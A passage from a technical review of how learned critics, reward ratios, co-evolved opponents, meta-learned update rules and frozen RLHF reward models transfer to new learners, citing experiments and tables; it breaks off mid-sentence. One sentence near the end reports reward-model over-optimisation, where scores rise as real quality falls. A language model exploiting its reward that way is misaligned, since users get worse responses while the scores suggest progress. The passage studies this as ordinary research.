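A critic can serve several learners if it has information about the one it is evaluating. Shan and colleagues use a language model as the critic. In the prompt, they give it the learner's size and recent average success rate, and ask it to judge the learner's ability from the partial solution. The critic reasons in writing, then gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers compared several critics by their error in predicting the success of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters.

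| Critic | Mean squared error without information about the learner | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no special training | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the learner's results | 0.058 | 0.051 |

GPT-5 is far better at maths than the model it was evaluating, but it predicted that model's success much less accurately than a small critic trained on the model's own results. The extra information helped every critic, though less than training did. Shan and colleagues contrast this with the success of untrained language models as judges, which assess a response without having to predict what a particular model will do next.

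In *V₀*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the critic a list of problems that the learner has attempted, with the result of each, and the critic predicts the learner's chance of solving a new problem. When the learner improves, the developers update the list rather than the critic's parameters. This is the same solution as giving an exploring agent its visit counts as an input.

They tested the critic on three language models during reinforcement learning, using a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first pass through the data, it scored 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary critic that trained alongside each model. Over all of training the gap was smaller, and for one model it almost disappeared (0.904 against 0.898). The critic predicts success only from the initial problem, so it cannot be used to identify which step of a solution was good.

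### Rewards from the ratio of two language models

Two language models can also define a reward between them. One is an expert, usually produced by further training, and the other is a reference, usually the same model before that training. The reward for a piece of text is

log(expert's probability of the text / reference's probability of the text)

This follows from the rule in the drawer example, where each new probability is proportional to the old one times e^(score/β). The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is therefore the score divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every option. This log ratio preserves the differences in reward between options, scaled by 1/β. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, relies on the same identity.

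Suppose there are three possible next words, and a new learner trains on the ratio with a penalty of equal weight for leaving its own starting point. In the ideal case, its probabilities change like this:

| Word | Reference | Expert | Log ratio | New learner before | New learner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | +1.10 | 10% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 20% | −0.69 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 20% | −0.69 | 30% | 20% |

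Ordinary distillation would have given the learner the expert's probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The ratio transfers only what changed between the reference and the expert, so the expert can be weaker than the learner. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this to train a stronger model on the change that reinforcement learning produced in a weaker one.

These rewards have two weaknesses. First, the credit they give to single words may not suit a new learner. Reinforcement learning on maths normally rewards only the final answer, so an expert may favour a word because it can continue well from there, as the strong solver does with step X. Jia and colleagues note that the log ratio mixes rewards with values, and a new learner may not be able to continue as the expert would. Second, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*,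 rewards computed from a language model's probabilities depend more on superficial wording than those from a network with a separate scoring layer, so they often generalise worse, especially when the wording changes.

### Transferring ratios to Qwen3-8B

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, tested which ratios can train another model. The learner was Qwen3-8B, which wrote its own solutions to maths problems while a frozen expert and a frozen reference scored every token. It began with an average of 18.4% on eight maths benchmarks. The text of the paper counts nine expert–reference pairs, but its results cover ten:

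| Expert | Reference | Expert's lead over reference | Learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Skywork-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised training | Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 18.2 |
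| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6 | 8.2 |

In the first six pairs, the expert had special training for the task. In the last four, it was mainly a larger or newer model. Wu and colleagues conclude that differences produced by task-directed training transfer consistently, while differences of scale transfer weakly or not at all. The results support this, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Two of the last four experts were less than two points better than their references, so there was little to transfer. In the last pair, the expert's lead over its reference was about the same as in the first pair, and the gain was nearly the same too.

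A ratio from late in one model's training also worked for a learner at the start of its own. The researchers used a Qwen3-4B checkpoint from step 1,200 of reinforcement learning as the expert and one from step 500 as the reference. The expert was only 5.4 points better than the reference, but the ratio raised the untrained Qwen3-8B by 25.0 points. The ratio between steps 500 and 100 produced a gain of only 9.6 points, although the gap between those checkpoints was similar, at 4.8 points. By contrast, a GAN discriminator from the end of training is of little use to a new generator.

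Success depended heavily on the learner's model family. The next table shows how many points six learners gained when trained with the same expert (Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning) and one of two references.

| Learner | Reference: Qwen3-4B | Reference: Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.55 | 17.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.88 | 28.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.84 | 29.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.74 | 6.74 |
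| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.05 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.44 | 5.76 |

With the Qwen3-4B reference, the same frozen objective worked well for training all three Qwen3 models but barely improved the Qwen2.5 models. Low starting ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-1.7B began only two points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gained 17.55 points. The distance between the learner's and the reference's probabilities didn't predict the result either. In one of the failed Qwen2.5 runs, accuracy rose on the training problems but stayed near zero on new ones. Sensitivity to wording could explain why model family matters so much, but the experiments don't test this directly.

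Wu and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5-3B reference as rescuing the failed transfers. The improvement is real but small, and it may have little to do with transferring a difference. When the reference is identical to the learner's starting point, the method reduces to ordinary distillation. Qwen2.5-3B's probabilities are close to Qwen2.5-7B's, so the Qwen2.5-7B learner was nearly copying the expert. The failure also seems to occur in only one direction, since the Skywork and DeepSeek pairs, both built on Qwen2.5 models, produced some of Qwen3-8B's largest gains.

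## Opponents and environments that evolve together with the learner

A step-level reward built from one model's completions can mislead another model, but the maths problems stay the same. In co-evolution, the opponents or tasks that determine a learner's score also change during training. A new learner that faces only the final ones may find them impossible, or may beat them with a trick that works only on them.

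An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, gives each one a score called its fitness, and copies the best candidates with small random changes to form the next generation. In co-evolution, fitness comes from contests with other evolving candidates. Researchers hope for an arms race, in which every improvement on one side gives the other side a slightly harder problem.

### How the opponents change the ranking

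Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied co-evolution in games so simple that the true quality of every candidate is known. Each candidate is a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. In one game, a contest compares two candidates only on the number where they are closest. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example with three candidates, A = (2, 2), B = (1, 4) and C = (4, 3), in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The numbers here are 2 higher than in their paper, which doesn't change the results.

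A beats B by 2 to 1 on the first number, where they are closest. The other two pairs are closest on the second number, where B beats C by 4 to 3 and C beats A by 3 to 2. If true quality is the sum of the two numbers, A has 4, B has 5 and C has 7.

The next table gives each candidate's win rate in three populations, counting a contest between identical candidates as half a win.

| Population | A | B | C |
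|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 50% | 15% | 85% |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 15% | 85% | 50% |

C always has the highest true quality, but its win rate ranks it first in one case, last in another and second in a third. More contests would only measure these win rates more precisely, so this kind of fitness is relative by definition.

If most of the population is A, C does best and spreads. B then does best against C, and A does best against B. Each newcomer beats the candidate it replaces, but after three changes the population is back where it started.

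When candidates compete within one population, their average score doesn't show whether they are improving. Every contest has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate is always 50%, whether the candidates are getting better, getting worse or cycling through the same strategies. With separate populations of predators and prey, a rising predator score could mean better predators or worse prey, and a level score could mean that both are improving at the same rate. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

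Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress against current opponents from historical progress against opponents from earlier generations and global progress against new opponents. Training scores measure only local progress. Simione and Nolfi report that competitive co-evolution experiments had most often produced cycles, in which populations abandon and rediscover similar strategies.

### When co-evolution stops making progress

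A circle of winners does not always cause cycling. Funes and Pujals analysed a simple algorithm that randomly changes a single candidate and keeps the new version if it beats the original. They prove that the candidate drifts in the average direction of all winning changes. In the game above, that direction is towards higher numbers, so the candidate improves at a steady speed on average despite the circles. In a perfectly balanced game, the winning changes cancel out and the candidate wanders at random. In deceptive games, the average of the winning changes leads to candidates that would lose to the original, so later candidates are increasingly likely to lose to much earlier ones.

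Watson and Pollack's own runs, which used lists of ten numbers, went less well. Noble notes in the lecture slides *Co-evolutionary Design II* that deciding contests by the number on which the two players differ least could even lower true quality.

Co-evolution can also fail in games where strategies don't beat one another in a circle. In the simplest version that Noble describes, each candidate is a single number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 both reached the maximum when each candidate faced 15 opponents. When each faced only one, the populations periodically "disengaged", which happens when one side gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. All the losers then have the same score, so selection can't favor a nearly good candidate over a terrible one. The same problem arises when every language-model response in a group receives a score of 0.8.

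### Evolving the tests for a sorting network

The best-known early success is Hillis's *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), which looked for a sorting network that could sort any 16 items with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. People had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

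Hillis first evolved 65,536 sorting networks at a time, scoring each one on a random sample of lists. The best working network used 65 comparisons. After a few generations, almost all viable networks sorted most of the lists correctly, so the scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones.

Hillis then added a second population, the "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it became common, and the flaw became a disadvantage. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the human record. Hillis gave all the networks a head start of 32 comparisons from the best known designs, but the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster than those without.

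Hillis points out that a list's usefulness for training depends on the networks it tests. A list that every current network sorts correctly no longer helps train them, though it might be useful to a new population. It remains a valid test, because a correct network must sort every list. A frozen set of evolved lists could therefore miss faults, but it would never reject a correct network. Testing all 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones would catch any fault, because a network that sorts them all can sort any 16 values.

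Parasites that are too difficult can cause disengagement, so *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) made them less harsh. Its results suggest that this helps with sorting networks too. Noble describes the idea as rewarding a parasite for distinguishing between networks, not simply for defeating them.

### Testing current individuals against their ancestors' opponents

Cliff and Miller (1995), who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a swap test for co-evolution. The test pits the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. If there has been an arms race, later individuals should beat earlier opponents. Cliff and Miller described their pursuers and evaders as good, but specially adapted to their opponents' current strategies.

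In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano extended the test to opponents from every generation, including later ones, and called it a Master Tournament. It has the same design as the tournament between GAN checkpoints. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast but could detect the predator only from a few centimetres away. Nolfi and Floreano evolved 100 predators and 100 prey in simulation for 100 generations, and repeated this ten times. During evolution, each individual faced the best opponents of the ten previous generations. A predator scored 1 for touching the prey within the time limit and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse.

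Later individuals did not reliably beat earlier opponents. Average performance in the Master Tournament across the ten runs did not rise. Even in the best run, predators did about as well against later generations of prey as against earlier ones.

The robots' behaviour explains why:

- Chasing works against prey that stay still near a wall.
- Moving fast works against chasers, because the prey is quicker.
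- Waiting and attacking at the right moment works against fast prey, which often come close by themselves.
- Staying still works against predators that wait, so the cycle starts again.

In the best run, the prey evolved fast movement at generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again at generations 58 and 98.

Changing the robots could prevent the cycle. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera, both sides improved significantly over the generations. They suggest that the original prey sensed too little to refine a strategy, so it could respond to a better predator only by switching to a different strategy.

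### New predators against frozen prey

Nolfi and Floreano also ran a form of the retraining test. They took the best prey from the end of co-evolution, froze it, and evolved a new population of predators against it from scratch. They did the same with frozen predators and new prey.

In the set-ups described so far, new populations trained against reused frozen opponents always reached optimal or nearly optimal performance, even when the Master Tournament showed that those opponents had become more general. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that there was always some simple, specialised way to beat any one opponent. A single frozen opponent is therefore a limited test of general skill, because a learner can beat it without being able to beat others.

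A harder set-up produced the opposite failure. The arena had 13 obstacles, and each robot carried a lamp and light sensors instead of a camera. Most of the evolved prey waited until the predator was about 10 cm away and then escaped. In eight of ten runs, the best new predators caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time. In nine of ten runs, the best co-evolved predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25% of the time, so the task was difficult but possible.

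The new predators failed because almost all of the first generation scored zero. If each predator has a 1% chance of a catch and gets ten attempts, about 90 of the 100 score zero. The other ten are just lucky, so breeding from them achieves nothing. The co-evolved predators never had this problem, because their first prey were beginners too.

### POET and obstacle courses that new agents could not learn

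Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved environments instead of opponents in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. The learner is a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross an obstacle course. It earns points for moving forward, loses 100 if it falls, and solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. This scoring rule is hand-written and stays fixed while the courses evolve.

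POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

1. It changes existing courses at random to make new ones, for instance by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if a current agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it favours courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on each other's courses, and replaces an agent if another one does better there.

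Wang and colleagues then tested whether new agents could learn the resulting courses directly. They used the same training algorithm as POET and made five attempts at each course.

| Course that POET created and solved | Best score of five new agents |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hillsides | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

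None came close to 230. The new agents walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped, which avoided the penalty for falling.

The objective is sound, since finishing the course still earns far more than stopping, but a beginner does better by stopping. Suppose that crossing a gap leads to ground worth 30 points before the next one. If the agent crosses with probability p, an attempt is worth 30p − 100(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 77%. An agent that succeeds half the time loses 35 points per attempt on average, so it learns to stop before it can become good at jumping. The POET agents had already learned to cross narrower gaps. In the terms of this reference, the course is limited by optimisation. The objective needs a learner with a better starting point, rather than the better data or correction that a flawed reward model needs.

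Wang and colleagues used a simple curriculum to train new agents towards courses that POET had generated. They started each agent on flat ground and moved the obstacles one step closer to those of the target course whenever the agent scored 200. The agents often solved the easiest group of target courses but fell well short on the two harder groups.

Agents seem to have picked up useful skills from unexpected courses. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing agent back to the flat ground, where it went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same amount of training. In three further runs without this copying between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

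The comparison may overstate POET's advantage. The researchers chose the test courses from those that POET had already solved, which favours POET. The curriculum agents got as many training steps as POET had used on the chain of courses leading to the target, but POET had also trained agents on many other courses that could have supplied useful skills. All the new agents used the same training algorithm, and a better one might have succeeded. The curriculum also used newly generated intermediate courses. Training a new agent on POET's own sequence of courses would test more directly whether that sequence can be reused.

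### What old opponents and outside tests preserve

Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed a "hall of fame", which saves the best individual from every generation and keeps using it as an opponent. This preserves the reward for skills that no current opponent tests. In the number game, suppose the hall of fame contains A, B and C in equal shares. Each then wins 50% of its contests, so the population gains nothing by switching among them. A new candidate (5, 5) would beat all three. If most of the opponents were B, however, A would win 85% of its contests and could spread without being a real improvement.

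Nolfi and Floreano tried this with their original robots by drawing the ten opponents at random from all previous generations. Performance in the Master Tournament rose steadily and ended close to the maximum, partly because the robots had trained on much the same test. In direct matches, the best robots from these runs tended to do better than the best from ordinary runs, but by less than expected from the tournament. When the prey had cameras, the robots from ordinary runs tended to win.

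Nolfi and Floreano argue that a hall of fame leaves robots facing mostly old opponents. By generation 100, a robot's ten opponents have only about a 10% chance of including the latest champion. The hall of fame therefore preserves progress against past opponents but somewhat slows progress against the newest strategies.

In a league, a learner trains against a pool of past and present opponents, often from several lines of training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league that also included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Such agents add strategies that the main agents might never produce themselves.

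*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that a growing pool of opponents can work well. It used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a shared computer memory. Each round evolved a new program against all the previous ones. The programs became generally robust, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. We would expect the runs to differ more if the programs had merely adapted to their own opponents.

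Another option, described by Noble, is to treat each opponent as a separate goal. This method keeps a candidate unless another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In the number game it would keep A, B and C, since each beats an opponent that another loses to. In poker, where a strategy's success depends heavily on the other players, the method produced better strategies than ordinary co-evolution.

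Fixed parts of the environment can preserve skills too. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a population is less likely to lose this skill when it changes strategy. Nolfi and Floreano tested robots in five different arenas instead of one and saw clear progress in some runs, but the average rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations.

The meaning of a score can still change under all of these methods, because the pool depends on what training produced. Only a fixed outside test can show whether scores from different runs or generations are comparable. Hillis had a complete test for sorting networks, but most games don't have one. In Go, researchers have trained programs that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs, so even a very strong record against familiar opponents can hide a serious weakness. An outside test is also a poor training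 objective if beginners all fail it, as the predators and walkers did.

The easy opponents in a stored history may be the most useful ones for a new learner. A beginner that never catches the final prey could still catch some of the early ones, and selection could then favor the beginners that catch more. Nolfi and Floreano froze only the best prey, so their failed runs don't show that reusing the whole sequence would fail.

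## Rewards and update rules learned across many learners

A stored history of opponents might help a new learner, but nobody chose those opponents with new learners in mind. Researchers can also search for an objective that works for new learners by using the retraining test during training. They train many fresh learners on candidate objectives, score the learners by the true objective, and favour the candidates whose learners do best.

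### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the designer's measure of success, F, from the reward r that the learner trains on. For a given learner A, the optimal reward is the r that maximises

average of F(everything A does in its lifetime, if it trains on r)

The average is over the environments A might face, and a lifetime is one whole training period. The designer's measure is one of the candidates for r, so the optimal reward can't do worse.

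It does far better in one of their experiments. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer scores the bird by how many worms it eats. The bird learns a model of the grid and plans with it, but it can detect a worm only on its own square and doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

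| Reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 for each worm | 1.1 |
| Always 0, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did worse than chance. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck and did not explore. The best reward gives 0.147 for eating plus a bonus of

0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An immediate repeat earns no bonus, and a repeat after ten steps earns 0.89. A count bonus shrinks for good, but this one recovers with time, which suits a task where food keeps reappearing.

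Singh and colleagues note that reward shaping could not solve this problem, because the bird needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour.

### How the best reward depends on the learner

The bird needs the bonus because of its poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared it with a planner that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. The planner ate 11.5 worms per 100 steps, while the forgetful bird ate 7.5 with its best reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's.

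They also varied how far ahead the bird plans, in a version where it can always see the worm. If it plans three steps ahead and the worm is five steps away, every plan has a value of zero and the bird moves at random. The researchers searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9:

- At depth 0 no reward helps, because the bird doesn't plan at all.
- At intermediate depths the bonus makes the bird search systematically. In some cases this is worth at least as much as two extra steps of planning.
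- From depth 8 the bird can always plan a route to the worm, and the designer's reward is already optimal.

The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner by definition, since the learner is part of the formula. The definition doesn't specify how much a learner loses by training on another learner's best reward, and Sorg and colleagues did not swap rewards between depths. Their last experiment suggests the loss can be small. The learner had to swing up a two-part arm, and it estimated values on grids of varying fineness. Roughly the same reward, the height of the arm's tip minus 0.1, was best at every fineness, although on the coarsest grid it was no better than the designer's reward.

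### Learning a reward over whole lifetimes

Testing candidates one at a time is slow. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, each defined by only seven numbers. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this kind of search with gradient steps that use knowledge of how the agent works. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the gradient approach to a neural reward network and whole lifetimes:

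1. The program creates a learner with random parameters and gives it a randomly chosen task.
2. The learner updates its policy several times, training only on the network's rewards.
3. The program measures the true reward that the learner now collects. It then calculates, by differentiating through the learner's updates, how a small change to the reward network would have changed that result, and adjusts the network accordingly.
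4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the lifetime ends, and a new random learner takes over.

A one-parameter example shows how step 3 works. Suppose a learner chooses left or right with equal probability, and only left earns a true reward. The learned reward is 0.5 for left and 0 for right. With a learning rate of 4, one policy-gradient update raises the probability of left to 62%. A learned reward of 0.6 for left would have raised it to 65%, so the program increases that reward.

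The result also depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.4 instead of 4, the same reward of 0.5 raises the probability of left to only 51%. An outer loop that uses one learning rate throughout can therefore fit its objective to that rate.

Zheng and colleagues give the reward network the learner's full history, including the true rewards the learner received. In one task, object A has a value between −1 and 1 that stays fixed for a learner's lifetime, B is always bad and C is mildly good. The network rewarded new learners for trying A and C in the first few episodes, then for returning to the better one. Performance was much worse without the history.

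The history that the network takes as input must also include the true reward. The network can therefore speed up learning where a reward already exists, but it can't replace missing human judgements the way a reward model can.

### New actions and new learning algorithms

Zheng and colleagues froze the reward network and used it to train new learners that differed from those in the outer loop. Some had their left and right moves swapped, along with their up and down moves. Others had four extra diagonal moves. A third group used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, although the network had been trained only with actor-critic learners, which adjust a policy directly using a critic. The frozen reward was useful to all three groups.

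MAML and RL², the two methods compared with the learned reward, transfer a policy instead. With the original controls, RL² learned faster than agents trained on the reward, because its policy could already navigate. With swapped controls, both policy methods did badly. The reward still worked because, much like AIRL's state-only reward, it depends on how the learner's situation changes and not on which action caused the change.

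These are small grid worlds, and the reward may still depend on the schedule used in training. In one task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The network learned to penalise whichever was currently favoured a few episodes before each swap, so that the learner would adapt quickly. With a different interval, the penalty would probably come at the wrong time.

### From learned losses to learned update rules

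A learned update rule replaces more of the algorithm than a learned reward does. It takes a learner's recent experience and outputs changes to the learner's policy and sometimes to its predictions. Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) used evolutionary search to find a loss function for policies. According to *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this method made learning much more efficient. MetaGenRL (2020) learned its loss by differentiating through the learner's updates, as Zheng's method does, but still relied on an ordinary value function.

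*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned update rule that also determines what the learner predicts. Each learner outputs a policy and 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a network that takes as input the learner's rewards, its predictions and the probabilities it gave to the chosen actions, and returns targets for both outputs. It never receives the observations or actions, so it can be applied to any game.

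After training on 15 toy environments, the 30 numbers encoded something close to a value function. Unlike a frozen critic, LPG contains only a method for learning values, and each new learner uses it to learn its own, just as it would keep its own visit counts.

The largest project so far is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025 (summarised in Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). The researchers trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two more collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30.

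| Objective | Trained on | Held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Policy Gradients | Simulated robots | Similar robot tasks | Transferred within the domain |
| MetaGenRL | A few simulated robots | Other simulated robots | Transferred across robots |
| LPG | 15 toy environments | Atari games | Above human level in 14 games, but behind the standard algorithm A2C overall |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Performed well with very different observations and actions |
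| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Performed well |

When LPG was moved to Atari, the learner changed as well as the environment. Most of the learners it was trained with were simple tables with one entry per state, whereas Atari requires neural networks. DiscoRL also worked for learners that had many more parameters and trained on much more data than those used to discover it. Of the frozen objectives described so far, these update rules have transferred across the widest range of learners and tasks, though they too need the true reward as an input.

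### Small networks and short training

Disco103 does less well with some small learners. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the frozen rule to train small networks for 4 million steps, whereas the learners used to discover it trained for 20 to 200 million. The Atari learners received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. For comparison, Gaspard trained the same kind of learner with an untrained rule, and similar small networks with DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm. The table gives average returns over five learners.

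| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Disco103 scored below DQN on four of the six tasks, and in Breakout it was barely better than an untrained rule. The four Atari games were part of its original training set, so unfamiliar games can't explain the poor results in Breakout and Space Invaders. The network, the observations and the training length all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Longer training helped in Qbert, where the average rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million.

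Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, found a more direct effect of training length. They used either Disco103 or MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, to train simulated robots to navigate as a team. MAPPO performed better after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after eight times as many.

Their short runs also show that a team's score can improve even when the learner gains no skill it can use without its trained partner. With Disco103, the team's return rose by 1.07. The researchers then ran a swap test, pairing the trained learner with its partner's untrained version, and the return was 0.12 lower than when both were untrained.

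The learning rate seems to matter less. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained learners with Disco103 on a simple catching game at two rates more than 30 times apart. They finished with scores of 0.974 and 0.995 out of about 1, and learners at the slower rate took nearly four times as many steps to reach their own target. The experiment changed one setting of the optimizer, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different optimizer.

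### Moving one learner's history to another

Disco103 has fixed weights but keeps an internal state that changes as a learner trains. Luo tested whether this state could be reused. One learner, the donor, trained for 400 updates, and a new learner then started with that internal state. The new learner's rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, while the donor's were either equally small or a thousand times larger than normal.

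| Donor's rewards | State free to change | State reset to the donor's after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the new learner's | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| A million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

A learner that started without any donor scored at least 0.8, so a mismatched training record was worse than none. When the new learner's rewards were a thousand times larger than normal, keeping a mismatched record fixed did almost no extra harm. The rule itself suits learners with a wide range of reward sizes, but its record of one learner's training can harm another. Letting the record change reduced the harm.

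Luo also found that Disco103's apparently faster recovery than DQN after the game's controls reversed came from the experimental set-up. DQN had been reusing more experience from before the reversal. When both stored the same amount, DQN recovered slightly better.

### Does variety explain the transfer?

A natural explanation for the good transfer is that an objective can't rely on one learner's peculiarities if it has to work for many learners. There is also fairly good evidence that varied environments help. Oh et al. found that LPG reached human level in more Atari games as they added toy environments, and that tasks where the first action determines a much later reward helped most. DiscoRL also improved with more numerous, diverse and complex environments. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which an automatic method for designing environments made learned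 rules generalise better.

These results don't isolate the effect of learner variety, because each added environment brings new learners and often more total training. Gaspard trained a DiscoRL-type rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. It beat an untrained rule on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, but it did worse than DQN on all six of those. Gaspard attributes the shortfall to too little variety, too little training or both, and the experiment can't separate the two.

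An objective can also transfer because of its design, even without varied learners in training. Zheng's reward worked for Q-learning although every learner in its outer loop was an actor-critic, and it worked with new controls because it ignored actions. LPG's restricted inputs prevent it from memorising particular games. However, LPG's training became unstable with fixed settings, so Oh, Hessel and colleagues let the program choose a learning rate for each environment, but they still had to select one by hand for each new use.

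Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between the methods for learning such algorithms. A direct test of learner variety would compare a rule discovered using learners with identical networks, learning rates and lifetimes against one discovered using learners with a mixture of them. Both rules would be discovered in the same environments with the same total number of steps, then tried on unfamiliar learners. Gaspard proposes a similar test of environment variety, which would compare repeating a fixed set of games with continually adding new ones for the same number of steps.

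## Frozen reward models used on different language models

Learned update rules such as Disco103 still need the true reward as an input. Developers of language models often have no true reward, so they train on a frozen reward model instead. Some download a public reward model that wasn't fitted to the language model they are training.

### The standard recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. This model is the starting policy. Reinforcement learning then maximises

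average reward-model score − λ × KL

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(current probability / starting probability) over the responses that the policy now generates. Suppose training has raised the probability of one response from 1% to 10%, and λ is 0.05, a common setting. Each time the policy generates that response, the penalty is 0.05 × log 10 = 0.12, so the response's score must be high enough to offset this. The ideal result follows the same rule as in the drawer example, with λ in place of β.

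In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while quality, as measured by a separate standard, falls. Over-optimisation is one reason developers commonly train for only a few passes through the prompts.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Over-optimisation comes from errors in the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a problem that can occur even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. For one prompt, the reward variance is

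average of (score − policy's average score)² over the policy's responses

This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen responses.

The simplest kind of policy shows why variance matters. A tabular policy stores one adjustable number for every possible response, and a higher number makes that response more likely. Without the KL penalty, training changes each number at a rate of

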